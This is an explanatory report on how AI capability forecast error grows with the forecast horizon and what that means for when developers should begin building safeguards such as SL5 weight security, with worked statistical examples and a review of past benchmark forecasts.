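# How AI capability forecast error grows with the forecast horizon, and when to begin safeguard work

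## Thresholds, lead times and forecast horizons in safeguard planning

A safeguard against a dangerous AI capability is anything that keeps the capability from doing serious harm. It might be a filter that blocks requests for help with a biological weapon, or a data centre secure enough to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the model. Safeguards take months or years to build, and nobody knows when the capability will arrive, so a developer or government that wants a safeguard ready in time has to start work based on a forecast. Forecasts of AI progress become less accurate as the forecast horizon grows, and how fast their accuracy falls largely determines how early the work should begin.

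If safeguard work starts too late, a model will have the capability that the work is meant to guard against before the safeguards are ready, or the developer will have to hold the model back. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists commitments to halt deployment or development when safeguards are not ready. If work starts too early, the developer spends money and staff time on a threat that is still years away, and the design may be out of date by the time it is needed.

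Companies already begin safeguard work before their models reach a capability threshold. OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach its "High" level in biology, where a model could meaningfully help novices create biological or chemical threats. It was already putting safeguards in place, although its models at the time, including o3, were still below that level.

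### Threshold, crossing date and lead time

A *capability threshold* is the level of a dangerous capability at which stated safeguards must be in place. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sets it at the point where access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with the tools they already have. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses "tripwire" for much the same thing. His six candidate tripwires include the ability to advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, and the ability to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically.

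Karnofsky wants tripwires only where the safeguards are hard to build. If a quick, inexpensive measure removes the risk, a developer can adopt it once the risk looks at all plausible. Forecasts likewise matter less for safeguards that take less time to build.

The *crossing date* is the date on which a model first reaches the threshold. It can be hard to observe. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stronger protections without having determined whether the model needed them, so a planner may be unable to date a crossing even after it has happened. The threshold can also change. According to the Google DeepMind paper, developers can be expected to revise their thresholds as society adapts to more capable AI. The calculations in later sections treat the threshold as a fixed line on a measurable scale, which makes the planner's problem look somewhat easier than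 it is.

*Safeguard lead time*, written L, is the time from starting work on a safeguard to having it in place. One such safeguard is security for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its owner's restrictions. RAND (2024) described five levels of security for weights. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), is for a system that could plausibly thwart most of the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states. RAND judged at the time that no one could yet achieve SL5 and that some of the work might take years.

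Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, set out which parts of that work have to come first. Their draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security engineers from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. It covers models past a capability threshold that the developer itself designates, and the main user they have in mind is a company close to fully automating its own AI research. Several of the requirements are slow for quite ordinary reasons:

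- The protected rooms need continuous walls, floor and ceiling, with shielding against stray radio signals, and builders have to design most of that in from the start.
- The AI chips need security features such as memory that the host computer cannot read. Chip makers must include these before tapeout, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory, so a customer who asks afterwards has to wait for a later chip.
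- The company needs people it has vetted for access to the weights, and an organisation able to keep vetting and monitoring them.

Thiergart and colleagues warn that developers cannot retrofit SL5 security measures at short notice. The task force wants SL5 to be available by 2028 or 2029, and a company to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to.

SL5 therefore has two lead times. The buildings, chips and staff take years, and final activation takes six months once those are in place. A company that planned only for the six months, and waited for a good forecast before starting, would be years late. Planners can instead start the slow parts on a vague forecast and leave the quick parts until they have a better one.

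### Forecast horizon and margin

The *forecast horizon* is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. A forecast made in March 2026 about the end of 2028 has a horizon of nearly three years. The *margin* is the extra time a planner allows, beyond the lead time, for error in the forecast. A planner who knew the crossing date exactly would start work one lead time before it and need no margin. Lead time depends on construction schedules, chip design and hiring, while margin depends on how wrong the forecast could be and how much risk of being late the planner will accept.

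In the best-known measure of AI progress, "horizon" refers to the length of a task rather than how far ahead a forecast is made. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had skilled people and AI models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the time a human needs for the task. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It was about two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025.

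METR's time horizon measures how hard a task a model can manage. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its current measurements, explains that it isn't the length of time an AI can work on its own; models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. To avoid confusion, this measure is called *task length* from here on, and "horizon" always means forecast horizon.

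Extending their trend in 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected models to reach a task length of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The forecast horizon, the time from the forecast to the predicted date, was therefore roughly three to six years. The researchers add that the trend could change and that real work may differ from their test tasks. Work on a safeguard with a two-year lead time would start in mid-2026 if planned for the early end of the predicted range and in mid-2029 if planned for the late end.

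### Being wrong about the level and being wrong about the date

A capability forecast can be wrong in two ways. *Level error* is being wrong about how capable models will be on a given date, and *date error* is being wrong about when they will reach a given level. On a chart of capability against time, level error is the vertical distance between the forecast and what happened, and date error is the horizontal distance. Safeguard planning depends on when models will reach a given level, but forecasts of next year's benchmark scores predict the level on a given date.

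How far an error in predicted capability shifts the predicted date depends on how fast capabilities are rising. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to mid-2026, when models trained to reason at length before answering set the records, while the best score among other models rose by about 6 points a year. If a forecast is 3.5 points too low and scores are rising by 14 points a year, models reach any given level about three months earlier than expected. At 6 points a year, they reach it about seven months early. Slower progress therefore makes it harder to predict when models will cross a threshold, though it helps planners in most other respects.

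Forecasts have some level error even at a horizon of zero, because measurements of today's models are imprecise. METR (2026) estimated the task length of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure task lengths above 16 hours. So the *capability gap*, the distance on the scale between today's best model and the threshold, is itself an estimate.

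### Spread and bias

Errors also differ in whether they cancel out. Forecasts have *spread* when some are too high and others too low, and *bias* when they tend to miss in the same direction.

In Epoch AI's record of the best models, the top score rose by six points between September and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 followed o1-mini. It rose by 0.3 points between August and October 2025, then by nearly three in the next six weeks. Part of this unevenness is probably noise, since the uncertainty range around a single model's score is often about four points wide. Even so, a forecaster who knew the average pace perfectly would have been too low in some of those periods and too high in others.

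Forecasts can also share a bias. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that the pace of improvement nearly doubled, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. Anyone who extended the earlier trend would have forecast too low. Averaging many such forecasts would not have corrected the error, because they all shared it. The forecasts might also have agreed closely with each other, which could be mistaken for accuracy.

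A planner can estimate the spread of forecast errors from past forecasts and choose a margin to cover it. Bias is much harder to cover, because most of the data that would reveal a change in the pace of progress arrive after the change. Forecasting the threshold crossing too early leaves finished safeguards unused for a while, but forecasting it too late means the model arrives before its safeguards are ready.

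### A running example

A fictional case makes these quantities easier to work with. All its numbers are invented, and they describe no real index, threshold or company.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Pace (μ), the average capability gain per month | 1 point |
| Volatility (K), the standard deviation of the monthly gain around that average | 1.5 points |
| Data behind these estimates | 24 months |
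| Capability gap today | 24 points |
| Safeguard lead time (L) | 6 months |
| Tolerated risk of lateness | 10% |

The pace is close to the real one, which is 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, or a little under 1.2 points a month. On that index, o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 are about 24 points apart.

Statisticians call the pace *drift*. A volatility of 1.5 points means that progress is uneven. If monthly gains follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them fall between −0.5 and 2.5 points. A record cannot fall, so the negative months are a flaw in the simplification, but this flaw should matter less over two years than over two months.

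The planner does not know the true pace and has to estimate it from only 24 months of data. The estimate is 1 point a month, but the real average could well be 0.8 or 1.2. This error arises by chance but acts like bias, because it pushes the forecast in the same direction for every month ahead. The next section explains how it combines with month-to-month variation.

The six-month lead time is about what the SL5 Task Force wants for final activation, and is much shorter than the years of preparation before it. The *tolerated risk of lateness* is the probability the planner will accept of models crossing the threshold before the safeguard is ready. The one-in-ten figure is a judgement about the stakes and can't be derived from any forecasting method. A government worried about weapons that could kill millions would probably want a much lower figure. A developer that could reliably pause a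 release might accept a higher one, because a late safeguard would delay the release rather than cause a disaster.

If the planner fixes the start date today and never revisits it, the margin has to cover forecast error all the way to the threshold, which is around two years away at about a point a month. That includes error from a run of fast months and from misjudging the pace at the start. A margin that large will usually be more than was needed, and the safeguard will often be finished months before any model makes it necessary.

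The alternative is to wait and forecast again later, perhaps when models have closed half the gap. The new forecast would cover less distance and draw on more data, so a smaller margin would be enough. But the safeguard would still take six months to build. If progress has sped up in the meantime, the planner may find the threshold only four months away, which is too soon to finish the safeguard however accurate the new forecast is.

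## How forecast error accumulates as the horizon lengthens

Uneven monthly progress and a misjudged pace both make a forecast less accurate as the horizon lengthens, but the error from misjudging the pace grows faster. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) gave a formula for the combined error and tested it on the cost histories of 53 technologies, including beer and DNA sequencing.

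### Two errors and how they add up

Their model is a *random walk with drift*. In each period a technology improves by a fixed average amount plus or minus a random shock. Farmer and Lafond applied it to the logarithm of cost, because a cost that falls by a steady percentage each year falls by a steady amount on a log scale. The same equations work for any measure that rises by a roughly steady amount, such as the capability scale in the running example:

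capability next month = capability this month + μ + shock

Here μ is the pace. The shocks follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K, the volatility. They are independent, so a good month doesn't change the chance that the next month will be good.

Shocks in this model are permanent. Suppose a developer finds a better training method in March, and the top score rises by 3 points more than usual. April's gain then adds to the higher score, and the score does not return to the old trend line. A forecast from February will be 3 points too low for every later month, unless other surprises offset the first.

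To forecast capability τ months ahead, the planner adds τ months of progress at the estimated pace, μ̂, to today's level:

forecast = today's level + μ̂ × τ

The estimate μ̂ is the average of the last m monthly gains. This equals the total rise over those months divided by m, so only the first and last measurements affect it. One unusually strong model at the end of the period therefore raises the estimated pace.

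Subtracting the forecast from what actually happens leaves the error:

error = τ × (μ − μ̂) + the sum of the next τ shocks

The size of each part follows from the rules for variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. When shocks are independent, their variances add, so τ future shocks have a total variance of τK² and a standard deviation of K√τ. The standard deviation grows more slowly than the horizon because good and bad months partly cancel out, so quadrupling the number of months only doubles it.

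An error in the pace doesn't cancel out. The average of m gains has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying by τ months of progress turns this into τ²K²/m. The standard deviation is Kτ/√m, which doubles whenever the horizon doubles. Since the past shocks that distorted the estimate are independent of future ones, the two variances add:

error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The squared term comes from earlier work in economics. Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, showed that uncertainty grows much faster with the horizon when forecasters account for error in their estimate of the trend.

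In the running example K is 1.5 points and m is 24 months, which gives these standard deviations:

| Horizon | Expected gain | Error from shocks | Error from the pace | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 points | 2.6 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 6 points | 3.7 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| 12 months | 12 points | 5.2 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| 24 months | 24 points | 7.3 | 7.3 | 10.4 |
| 48 months | 48 points | 10.4 | 14.7 | 18.0 |

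The combined error is smaller than the sum of its two parts because their variances add. At three months, nearly all of the error comes from shocks. The two parts are equal at 24 months, when the forecast horizon matches the length of the data record, and beyond that the misestimated pace contributes more. There is about a two-in-three chance that capability will rise by between 14 and 34 points over the next 24 months, a range centered on the planner's 24-point threshold.

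More data would reduce only the error from estimating the pace. With 60 months of history instead of 24, the combined error 24 months ahead would fall from 10.4 points to 8.7. Even with unlimited history, it could not fall below 7.3 points, because nobody can observe future shocks.

As the horizon lengthens, forecast error shrinks relative to the expected gain. The error is nearly as large as the expected gain at three months, but a little over 40% of it at 24 months. With the same 24 months of data, it would level off at around 30% at longer horizons. A planner can therefore predict whether models will improve a lot over four years more reliably than exactly how much they will improve.

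### Volatility is an estimate too

So far the planner has known K exactly. In practice the planner estimates it from the same m monthly gains, and a quiet stretch of data will make it look too small. Farmer and Lafond allow for this with a further factor. Measured against the estimated K², the expected squared error is:

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The factor arises because the error, divided by its estimated standard deviation, follows Student's t distribution instead of the normal distribution. Student's t has thicker tails, so large errors are more common. With m − 1 degrees of freedom, its variance is (m − 1)/(m − 3).

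In the running example, the factor is 23/21, which raises the standard deviation at 24 months from 10.4 points to 10.9. The table omits the factor because this difference is small. With only five past gains, the factor is 2, so the expected squared error doubles. The formula does not apply with three or fewer gains, because the variance is no longer finite.

### What if shocks were temporary?

Many forecasters draw a straight line through past scores and extend it. If they use the usual statistics for the uncertainty around that line, they assume a different model, in which capability follows a fixed trend and each month's deviation disappears by the next. A score 3 points above the line in March would then be no reason to expect an above-trend score in April.

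*Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models* (Clements and Hendry, 2000) compares the two. If the forecaster knows a fixed trend exactly, the error is the same size at every horizon, because only the noise on the date being forecast affects it. If the forecaster has to estimate the trend, the error grows with the horizon, but from a much smaller base. Temporary noise that produced the same monthly ups and downs as the running example would leave an error of about 1.6 points at 24 months, compared with 10.4 for the random walk.

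Choosing the wrong model can therefore make a forecast look far more certain than it is. Clements and Hendry simulated random walks of 100 periods and fitted straight lines to them. The true spread of the estimated slopes was about twelve times what the standard formula gave. Conversely, when they simulated a fixed trend and analysed it as a random walk, the standard formula overstated the uncertainty in the slope about tenfold.

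For technology costs, Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons. Measured AI capability probably reflects a mixture of lasting changes and temporary noise. A better training method has a lasting effect because developers can keep using it, but a lucky benchmark run is no evidence of how the next model will perform. If much of the 1.5-point volatility were measurement noise, errors would grow more slowly than the table shows. A planner who can separate the noise from the lasting changes should use only the lasting part for K and treat the noise as an extra error of fixed size.

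### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each technology, they went back to each possible year, used the five most recent annual changes in cost to estimate the rate of change, and forecast the cost in every later year for which they had data. This produced 6,391 forecasts with horizons of up to 20 years. They divided each error by that technology's estimated volatility so that they could pool errors for products as different as milk and memory chips.

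The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but they were larger. With independent shocks, the formula gave only about half the observed squared error, so a typical error was about 1.4 times the predicted size.

Farmer and Lafond could close this gap by letting shocks carry over from one year to the next. In their extended model, a shock of 1 this year adds another θ next year, where θ is an autocorrelation parameter. Setting θ to 0.63 matched the observed errors well at nearly every horizon. With that value, a shock of 1 eventually shifts the level by 1.63, so errors over many years are larger than expected from the variation in single years.

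Farmer and Lafond chose the θ of 0.63 to fit the forecast errors. When they instead estimated θ from each cost series and averaged the results, they got about 0.25, which was too low to explain the errors. Their series are too short to show which value is right, and the higher one may be compensating for something the model leaves out, such as slow changes in the pace.

If the monthly gains in the running example had an autocorrelation parameter of 0.63, the standard deviation would rise from 4.1 to 5.4 points at six months, and from 10.4 to 14.1 at 24 months. Nobody has shown that monthly AI progress follows this pattern. Model releases might produce the reverse, with a large jump followed by a month or two of little gain. Still, assuming independent shocks led to overconfident forecasts for the technologies in the test, so a cautious planner would treat the table's figures as closer to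 a minimum than a best guess.

In the test, technologies also tended to improve slightly more slowly than forecast at the longest horizons. Up to 11 years ahead, this bias was too small to distinguish from chance, and few series were long enough to test longer horizons. For safeguard planning, overestimating progress would be less harmful than underestimating it.

### Faster progress is less steady

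Technologies that improved faster also improved less steadily. The cost of milk fell by about 2% a year, and a typical shock moved it by about 2%. Transistor costs fell by about 39% a year, and a typical shock moved them by roughly a quarter. DNA sequencing costs fell by 57% a year, and a typical shock multiplied or divided them by 2.3. Across the 53 technologies, a linear fit between rate of improvement and volatility explained 87% of the variation in volatility.

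Farmer and Lafond did not expect this link and offer two possible explanations. Investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or faster improvement may amplify any fluctuations.

In one version of the fit, a technology that improves twice as fast has about 65% more volatility. If the same held for AI, doubling the pace in the running example would raise K from 1.5 to about 2.5 points and the error at 24 months from 10.4 to about 17 points. A planner who raised their estimate of the pace but kept the old volatility would then be too confident. However, the evidence compares different technologies, and a single technology that speeds up may not follow the same pattern.

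### Forecasting from inputs instead of dates

Forecasts can also be based on the causes of progress instead of on time alone. In manufacturing, the usual method is the *experience curve*, on which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) ran the same kind of test on 51 technologies and found that experience curves only slightly outperformed a simple trend over time, even though the forecasters in effect knew future production in advance.

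Cumulative production usually grows at a nearly constant rate, which makes it hard to tell apart from the passage of time. When the rate is exactly constant, the error formula for experience curves is identical to K²(τ + τ²/m). Lafond and colleagues also had to allow for autocorrelation, for which they used 0.19, the average across most of their series.

The closest equivalent for AI would be a forecast based on the computing power that developers use for training. By analogy, it would add little to a forecast based on dates while computing power grows steadily. It would help more if that growth were about to change, because a forecast based on dates would extend the old pace. The forecaster would then also have to forecast computing power, which would introduce further errors.

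### Evidence from 150 years of economic data

Economists have tested forecasts at horizons longer than 20 years. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) used 136 series of about 150 years each, covering up to 18 countries. For each series, they forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years and gave a range that should contain the outcome 68% of the time. A method is well calibrated if about 68% of its ranges do contain the outcome.

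A random walk without drift was reasonably well calibrated at horizons of 10 and 25 years for series that wander without an obvious trend, such as interest rates. AI capability looks more like series that trend upwards, such as output per person or the price level. Lunsford and West forecast the growth rates of these upward-trending series using six methods, one of which is equivalent to a random walk with drift. That method's 68% ranges were too narrow. In the median case, they contained the outcome 50% of the time at 10 years, 42% at 25 years and 27% at 50 years.

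A method that let fast growth in one year carry over into the next did much better, with median rates of 70% at 10 years and 66% at 25. The simpler method did about as well at 10 years for series with little carry-over, such as the growth of output and productivity. As with technology costs, ranges that assumed shocks were independent were too narrow for series in which the shocks were related.

None of the six methods was well calibrated at 50 years. Lunsford and West began with 48 years of data, so the forecast horizon was about as long as the data record. A planner who uses 24 months of AI data to forecast 24 months ahead is in a similar position. The comparison is loose, partly because 150 years contain only about two separate 50-year test periods. In addition, Farmer and Lafond forecast over horizons up to four times as long as their data record, and their errors still matched the formula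 after they allowed for autocorrelation.

### When the pace itself changes

The formula covers the error from misestimating a constant pace, but the true pace may change after the forecast. Clements and Hendry note that structural breaks (lasting changes in how a series behaves) are likely a main cause of forecast failure in economics.

If the pace in the running example doubles the day after the forecast, from 1 point a month to 2, the forecast will be 12 points too low after 12 months and 24 points too low after 24 months. Under the model, an underestimate that large at 24 months has only about a 1% chance. Yet Epoch AI found that the real pace of AI improvement nearly doubled around April 2024, in a record only a few years long. The formula therefore probably makes such surprises in AI look much rarer than they are.

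Gradual changes in pace also add error. Suppose the pace shifts each month by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05 points. Each shift affects every later month, so its effect accumulates, and the variance these shifts add grows roughly with the cube of the horizon. The added error is only 1.3 points at 12 months, but 3.5 at 24 and nearly 10 at 48. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that a varying pace can make squared errors grow faster than the square of the horizon, but they saw no sign of this in their cost data. Those data contain several clear breaks, which contributed to the errors they measured, but the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

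Because the pace of progress may change, it is also harder to choose how much history to use. Farmer and Lafond found that errors kept falling as they lengthened the history from four years to 16, as expected if the pace is constant. For AI, a longer history may include a period of slower progress. Using only the latest 12 months avoids some of that problem, but in the running example it raises the error at a 12-month horizon from 6.4 points to 7.3, even if the pace never changes.

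Forecasters can account for some changes in growth rate. The spread of a new technology often follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the market fills up. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for forecasting such curves, but its 90% range for the world's annual solar electricity in 2050 still spans a factor of 16, from about 18 to 290 petawatt-hours. The method forecasts how widely people use a technology, and AI capability may not follow an S-curve on any timescale that matters to a planner.

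Progress that speeds itself up is harder to forecast. If AI models do a growing share of AI research, each gain in capability could make the next one come sooner. Suppose capability starts out rising by 1 point a month, and each point gained raises that monthly pace by 0.02 points. Capability then rises by about 30 points in 24 months, rather than the 24 it would gain at a constant pace. An unexpected extra 3 points at the start also grows to nearly 5 by the end. Farmer and Lafond point to some precedent in computing, where studies covering long periods have found that improvement accelerated. They suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

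### How far cost data can guide AI forecasts

The strongest evidence for the formula comes from annual cost data for manufactured goods, many of them industrial chemicals. AI capability differs from these costs in ways that affect the result.

The technologies in the test are a favourable selection. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster in the early years of nuclear power could not have known to leave it out. For several decades, expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three. Lafond and colleagues, whose data largely overlap with Farmer and Lafond's, warn of a strong sample bias because the series come from examples that earlier researchers chose to publish. Errors could well be larger for a technology picked in advance.

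Another difference is that a dollar per watt means much the same thing from one decade to the next, apart from inflation, while a point near the top of a capability index may not represent the same amount of progress as a point near the bottom. Researchers construct the index from whichever benchmarks they have, so a steady pace on it could partly reflect how they built it.

AI records also rise in jumps when developers release new models, so monthly gains don't follow a bell curve. This should matter less over long horizons. Farmer and Lafond simulated shocks with thicker tails than a bell curve and found that they increased errors mostly at short horizons.

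The last difference is that forecasters can't check the formula for AI the way Farmer and Lafond checked it for costs. Farmer and Lafond had to pool dozens of technologies to test their error ranges, because most of the individual series were too short to show how shocks carried over. AI has only one history, and its benchmarks tend to rise and fall together because the same few models set the records. The cost data are most useful for showing how error grows, which is roughly with the square root of the horizon at first and later in proportion to it. The size of the error for AI has to be estimated from AI's own forecasting record.

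## How far off AI capability forecasts have been at different horizons

Forecasters looking one year ahead have predicted some AI benchmark scores almost exactly and missed others by as much as 20 percentage points. Those looking up to three years ahead did worse. In a 2022 tournament, people with strong forecasting records gave, on average, less than a 10% chance to the results that AI systems later achieved. Most of the large errors were underestimates.

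The public record of AI capability forecasts is small. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people what models would achieve by the end of that year, and Epoch AI later compared their answers with the outcomes. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a formula to forecast what models would achieve by almost the same date. For longer horizons, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 2022 tournament among experts and "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. Kwa and colleagues extended METR's task-length trend several years ahead.

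| Horizon | Who forecast, and when | Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | AI Digest survey, start of 2025 (medians) | RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems, human experts = 1 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| 1 year | AI Digest survey | FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| 1 year | AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| 1 year | AI Digest survey | OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
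| 1 year | AI Digest survey | Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| 1 year | AI Digest survey | OpenAI's biological and chemical risk level rises to "high" | 30% chance | It rose |
| 11 months | Pimpale and colleagues, February 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 54% with a simple setup, 87% with the best | 80.9% |
| 11 months | Pimpale and colleagues | Cybench | 55% simple, 66% best | 82% |
| 11 months | Pimpale and colleagues | RE-Bench | 0.73 simple | 1.13 |
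| Up to 3 years | Tournament, 2022 | Score reached on MATH: competition problems | Superforecasters 9.3%, experts 21.4% | Reached |
| Up to 3 years | Tournament, 2022 | Score reached on MMLU: exam questions in many subjects | 7.2%, 25% | Reached |
| Up to 3 years | Tournament, 2022 | Score reached on QuALITY: questions about long texts | 20.1%, 43.5% | Reached |
| 3 years | Tournament, 2022 | Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3%, 8.6% | July 2025 |
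| 3 to 6 years | Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | Task length of 167 hours | Mid-2028 to mid-2031 | About 40 hours by November 2026, ahead of the trend |

### One year ahead

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median survey forecast was off by an average of 10 percentage points. The largest miss was on Cybench, where the best score was 35% when the survey opened. Respondents expected a gain of 27 points, but models gained 47.

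A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts. Epoch AI found that some had judged the benchmark to be hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that does well at cybersecurity contests might attract scrutiny. A planner could also misjudge what companies will publish, and would then confuse a gap in the published scores with a gap in capability.

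Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had just announced o3, which raised the record from 55% to 71.7%, and respondents expected scores to keep rising until they were close to the maximum. Epoch AI's analyst found their reasons sensible and couldn't fully explain why scores stopped near 81%.

Some of the outcomes are also uncertain. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the forecast error from about 6 points to about 13. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and stronger, untested models might have scored higher.

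The questions about OpenAI's risk levels come closest to what a safeguard planner needs to know. The cybersecurity and model autonomy levels both rose from "low" to "medium", which the median respondent had given a 60% and a 65% chance respectively. The chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear level rose from "medium" to "high", which the median respondent had given only a 30% chance. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, during the year, so that question could not be scored.) Many respondents had argued that models would struggle to devise new threats, and Epoch AI's analyst agrees. But OpenAI's definition of "high" also covered giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, which respondents did not expect models to do.

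A forecast of 30% would have been good enough for some decisions, though it looks poor in hindsight. If a planner with the running example's six-month lead time and 10% tolerated risk of lateness had waited six months to start, the work would have finished at the end of the year, with a 30% chance of being late. The planner would have had to start earlier, even though the forecast implied that the threshold would probably not be crossed.

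The AI Digest recruited the 421 respondents mainly through its newsletter and X, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's analyst thinks they probably expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else. A more typical group would presumably have forecast lower scores and so missed by more on Cybench and OSWorld. Within the survey, however, respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

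### A formula tested on the same year

Pimpale and colleagues wanted a method that needed only public information. Developers of leading models rarely disclose how much computing power they use for training, but they do announce release dates. The method has two steps:

rating = a × release date + b

score = σ(c × rating + d)

The rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. It is an Elo rating, as used in chess. The researchers first fit a straight line to the best models' ratings over time. They then fit an S-shaped curve, σ, that converts a rating into a benchmark score between 0 and 100%.

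Separating the steps has two advantages. Ratings have no ceiling, so a straight-line trend can continue where a percentage score would have to level off. The second step can also use data from weaker models, which greatly outnumber record-setting ones, because the relationship between general ability and benchmark score should be the same for both.

To test the method, Pimpale and colleagues took 38 models with scores on six benchmarks and sorted them by release date into four groups. They predicted each group after the first by fitting the formula to all the earlier groups. For the best models, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points. Predicting scores directly from release dates, without the rating, gave 12.5 points. Replacing the rating with a composite of benchmark scores gave 8.2, but fewer of the leading models had the scores needed for that version.

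The researchers then forecast scores for January 2026, separately for models with simple tools and prompts and for models with the best published setups. The table lists record scores, so the second forecast is the fairer comparison. It was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. For RE-Bench they had no data on the best setups, and their forecast of 0.73 was well below the record of 1.13. They had warned that the method might be too conservative because it left out the gains from letting models do more computation while answering.

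The setup used to run a model can change its score by more than the error in a one-year forecast. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the researchers' simple setup and 62.2% in the best public one. This 29-point difference is larger than any of the survey's errors. A planner therefore has to decide what kind of user the threshold is about, because a well-funded attacker would be more likely to use the best setup.

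The formula and the survey respondents made nearly the same errors. The formula gave 87% for SWE-bench Verified and 66% for Cybench, while the respondents gave 88% and 62%. Their agreement was not evidence of accuracy, because both relied on the same recent history of AI progress.

### Up to three years ahead

The 2022 tournament included 169 superforecasters and experts on nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. Outcomes are now known for 38 of its 172 questions. On the four AI benchmark questions, experts gave what happened an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave it 9.7%.

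The four results amount to one or two independent surprises for the superforecasters, because the same advances in language models raised scores on all four tests. Anyone who underestimated those advances would have been surprised four times. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about one in 32,000, which therefore greatly exaggerates how wrong they were. The surprises were still large, especially the Olympiad gold medal, to which superforecasters gave about one chance in 43.

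The same people overestimated progress on climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their errors on AI. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

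Individual participants also failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends. The median forecasts were considerably more accurate than individual ones, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that they beat the rule either. The comparison covers all 38 questions, many of them about rare events or slow-moving quantities, so it is weak evidence that a trend line would have done well on AI. Still, it suggests that a planner should have a good reason before replacing a trend with expert opinion.

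### The extrapolation to month-long tasks

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) estimated that the length of tasks AI systems could complete had doubled every 207 days over six years, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues concluded that if that trend continued, AI systems would be able to carry out month-long projects by the end of the decade. Their central estimate for reaching 167 hours, one working month, was mid-2029.

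That date is still in the future, but models have already moved ahead of the trend. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news outlet The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

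Extrapolating a single trend avoids some of the problems of comparing different forecasts. The table below starts from o3's task length of 110 minutes in April 2025 and doubles it every 207 days. A work week counts as 40 hours.

| Date and model | Horizon | Task length on the trend | Measured task length | Error in the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, GPT-5 | 4 months | 2 h 40 min | 2 h 17 min | 1.5 months too early |
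| November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 months | 3 h 50 min | 4 h 49 min | 2 months too late |
| November 2026, best models | 19 months | 13 h | About 40 h | 11 months too late |

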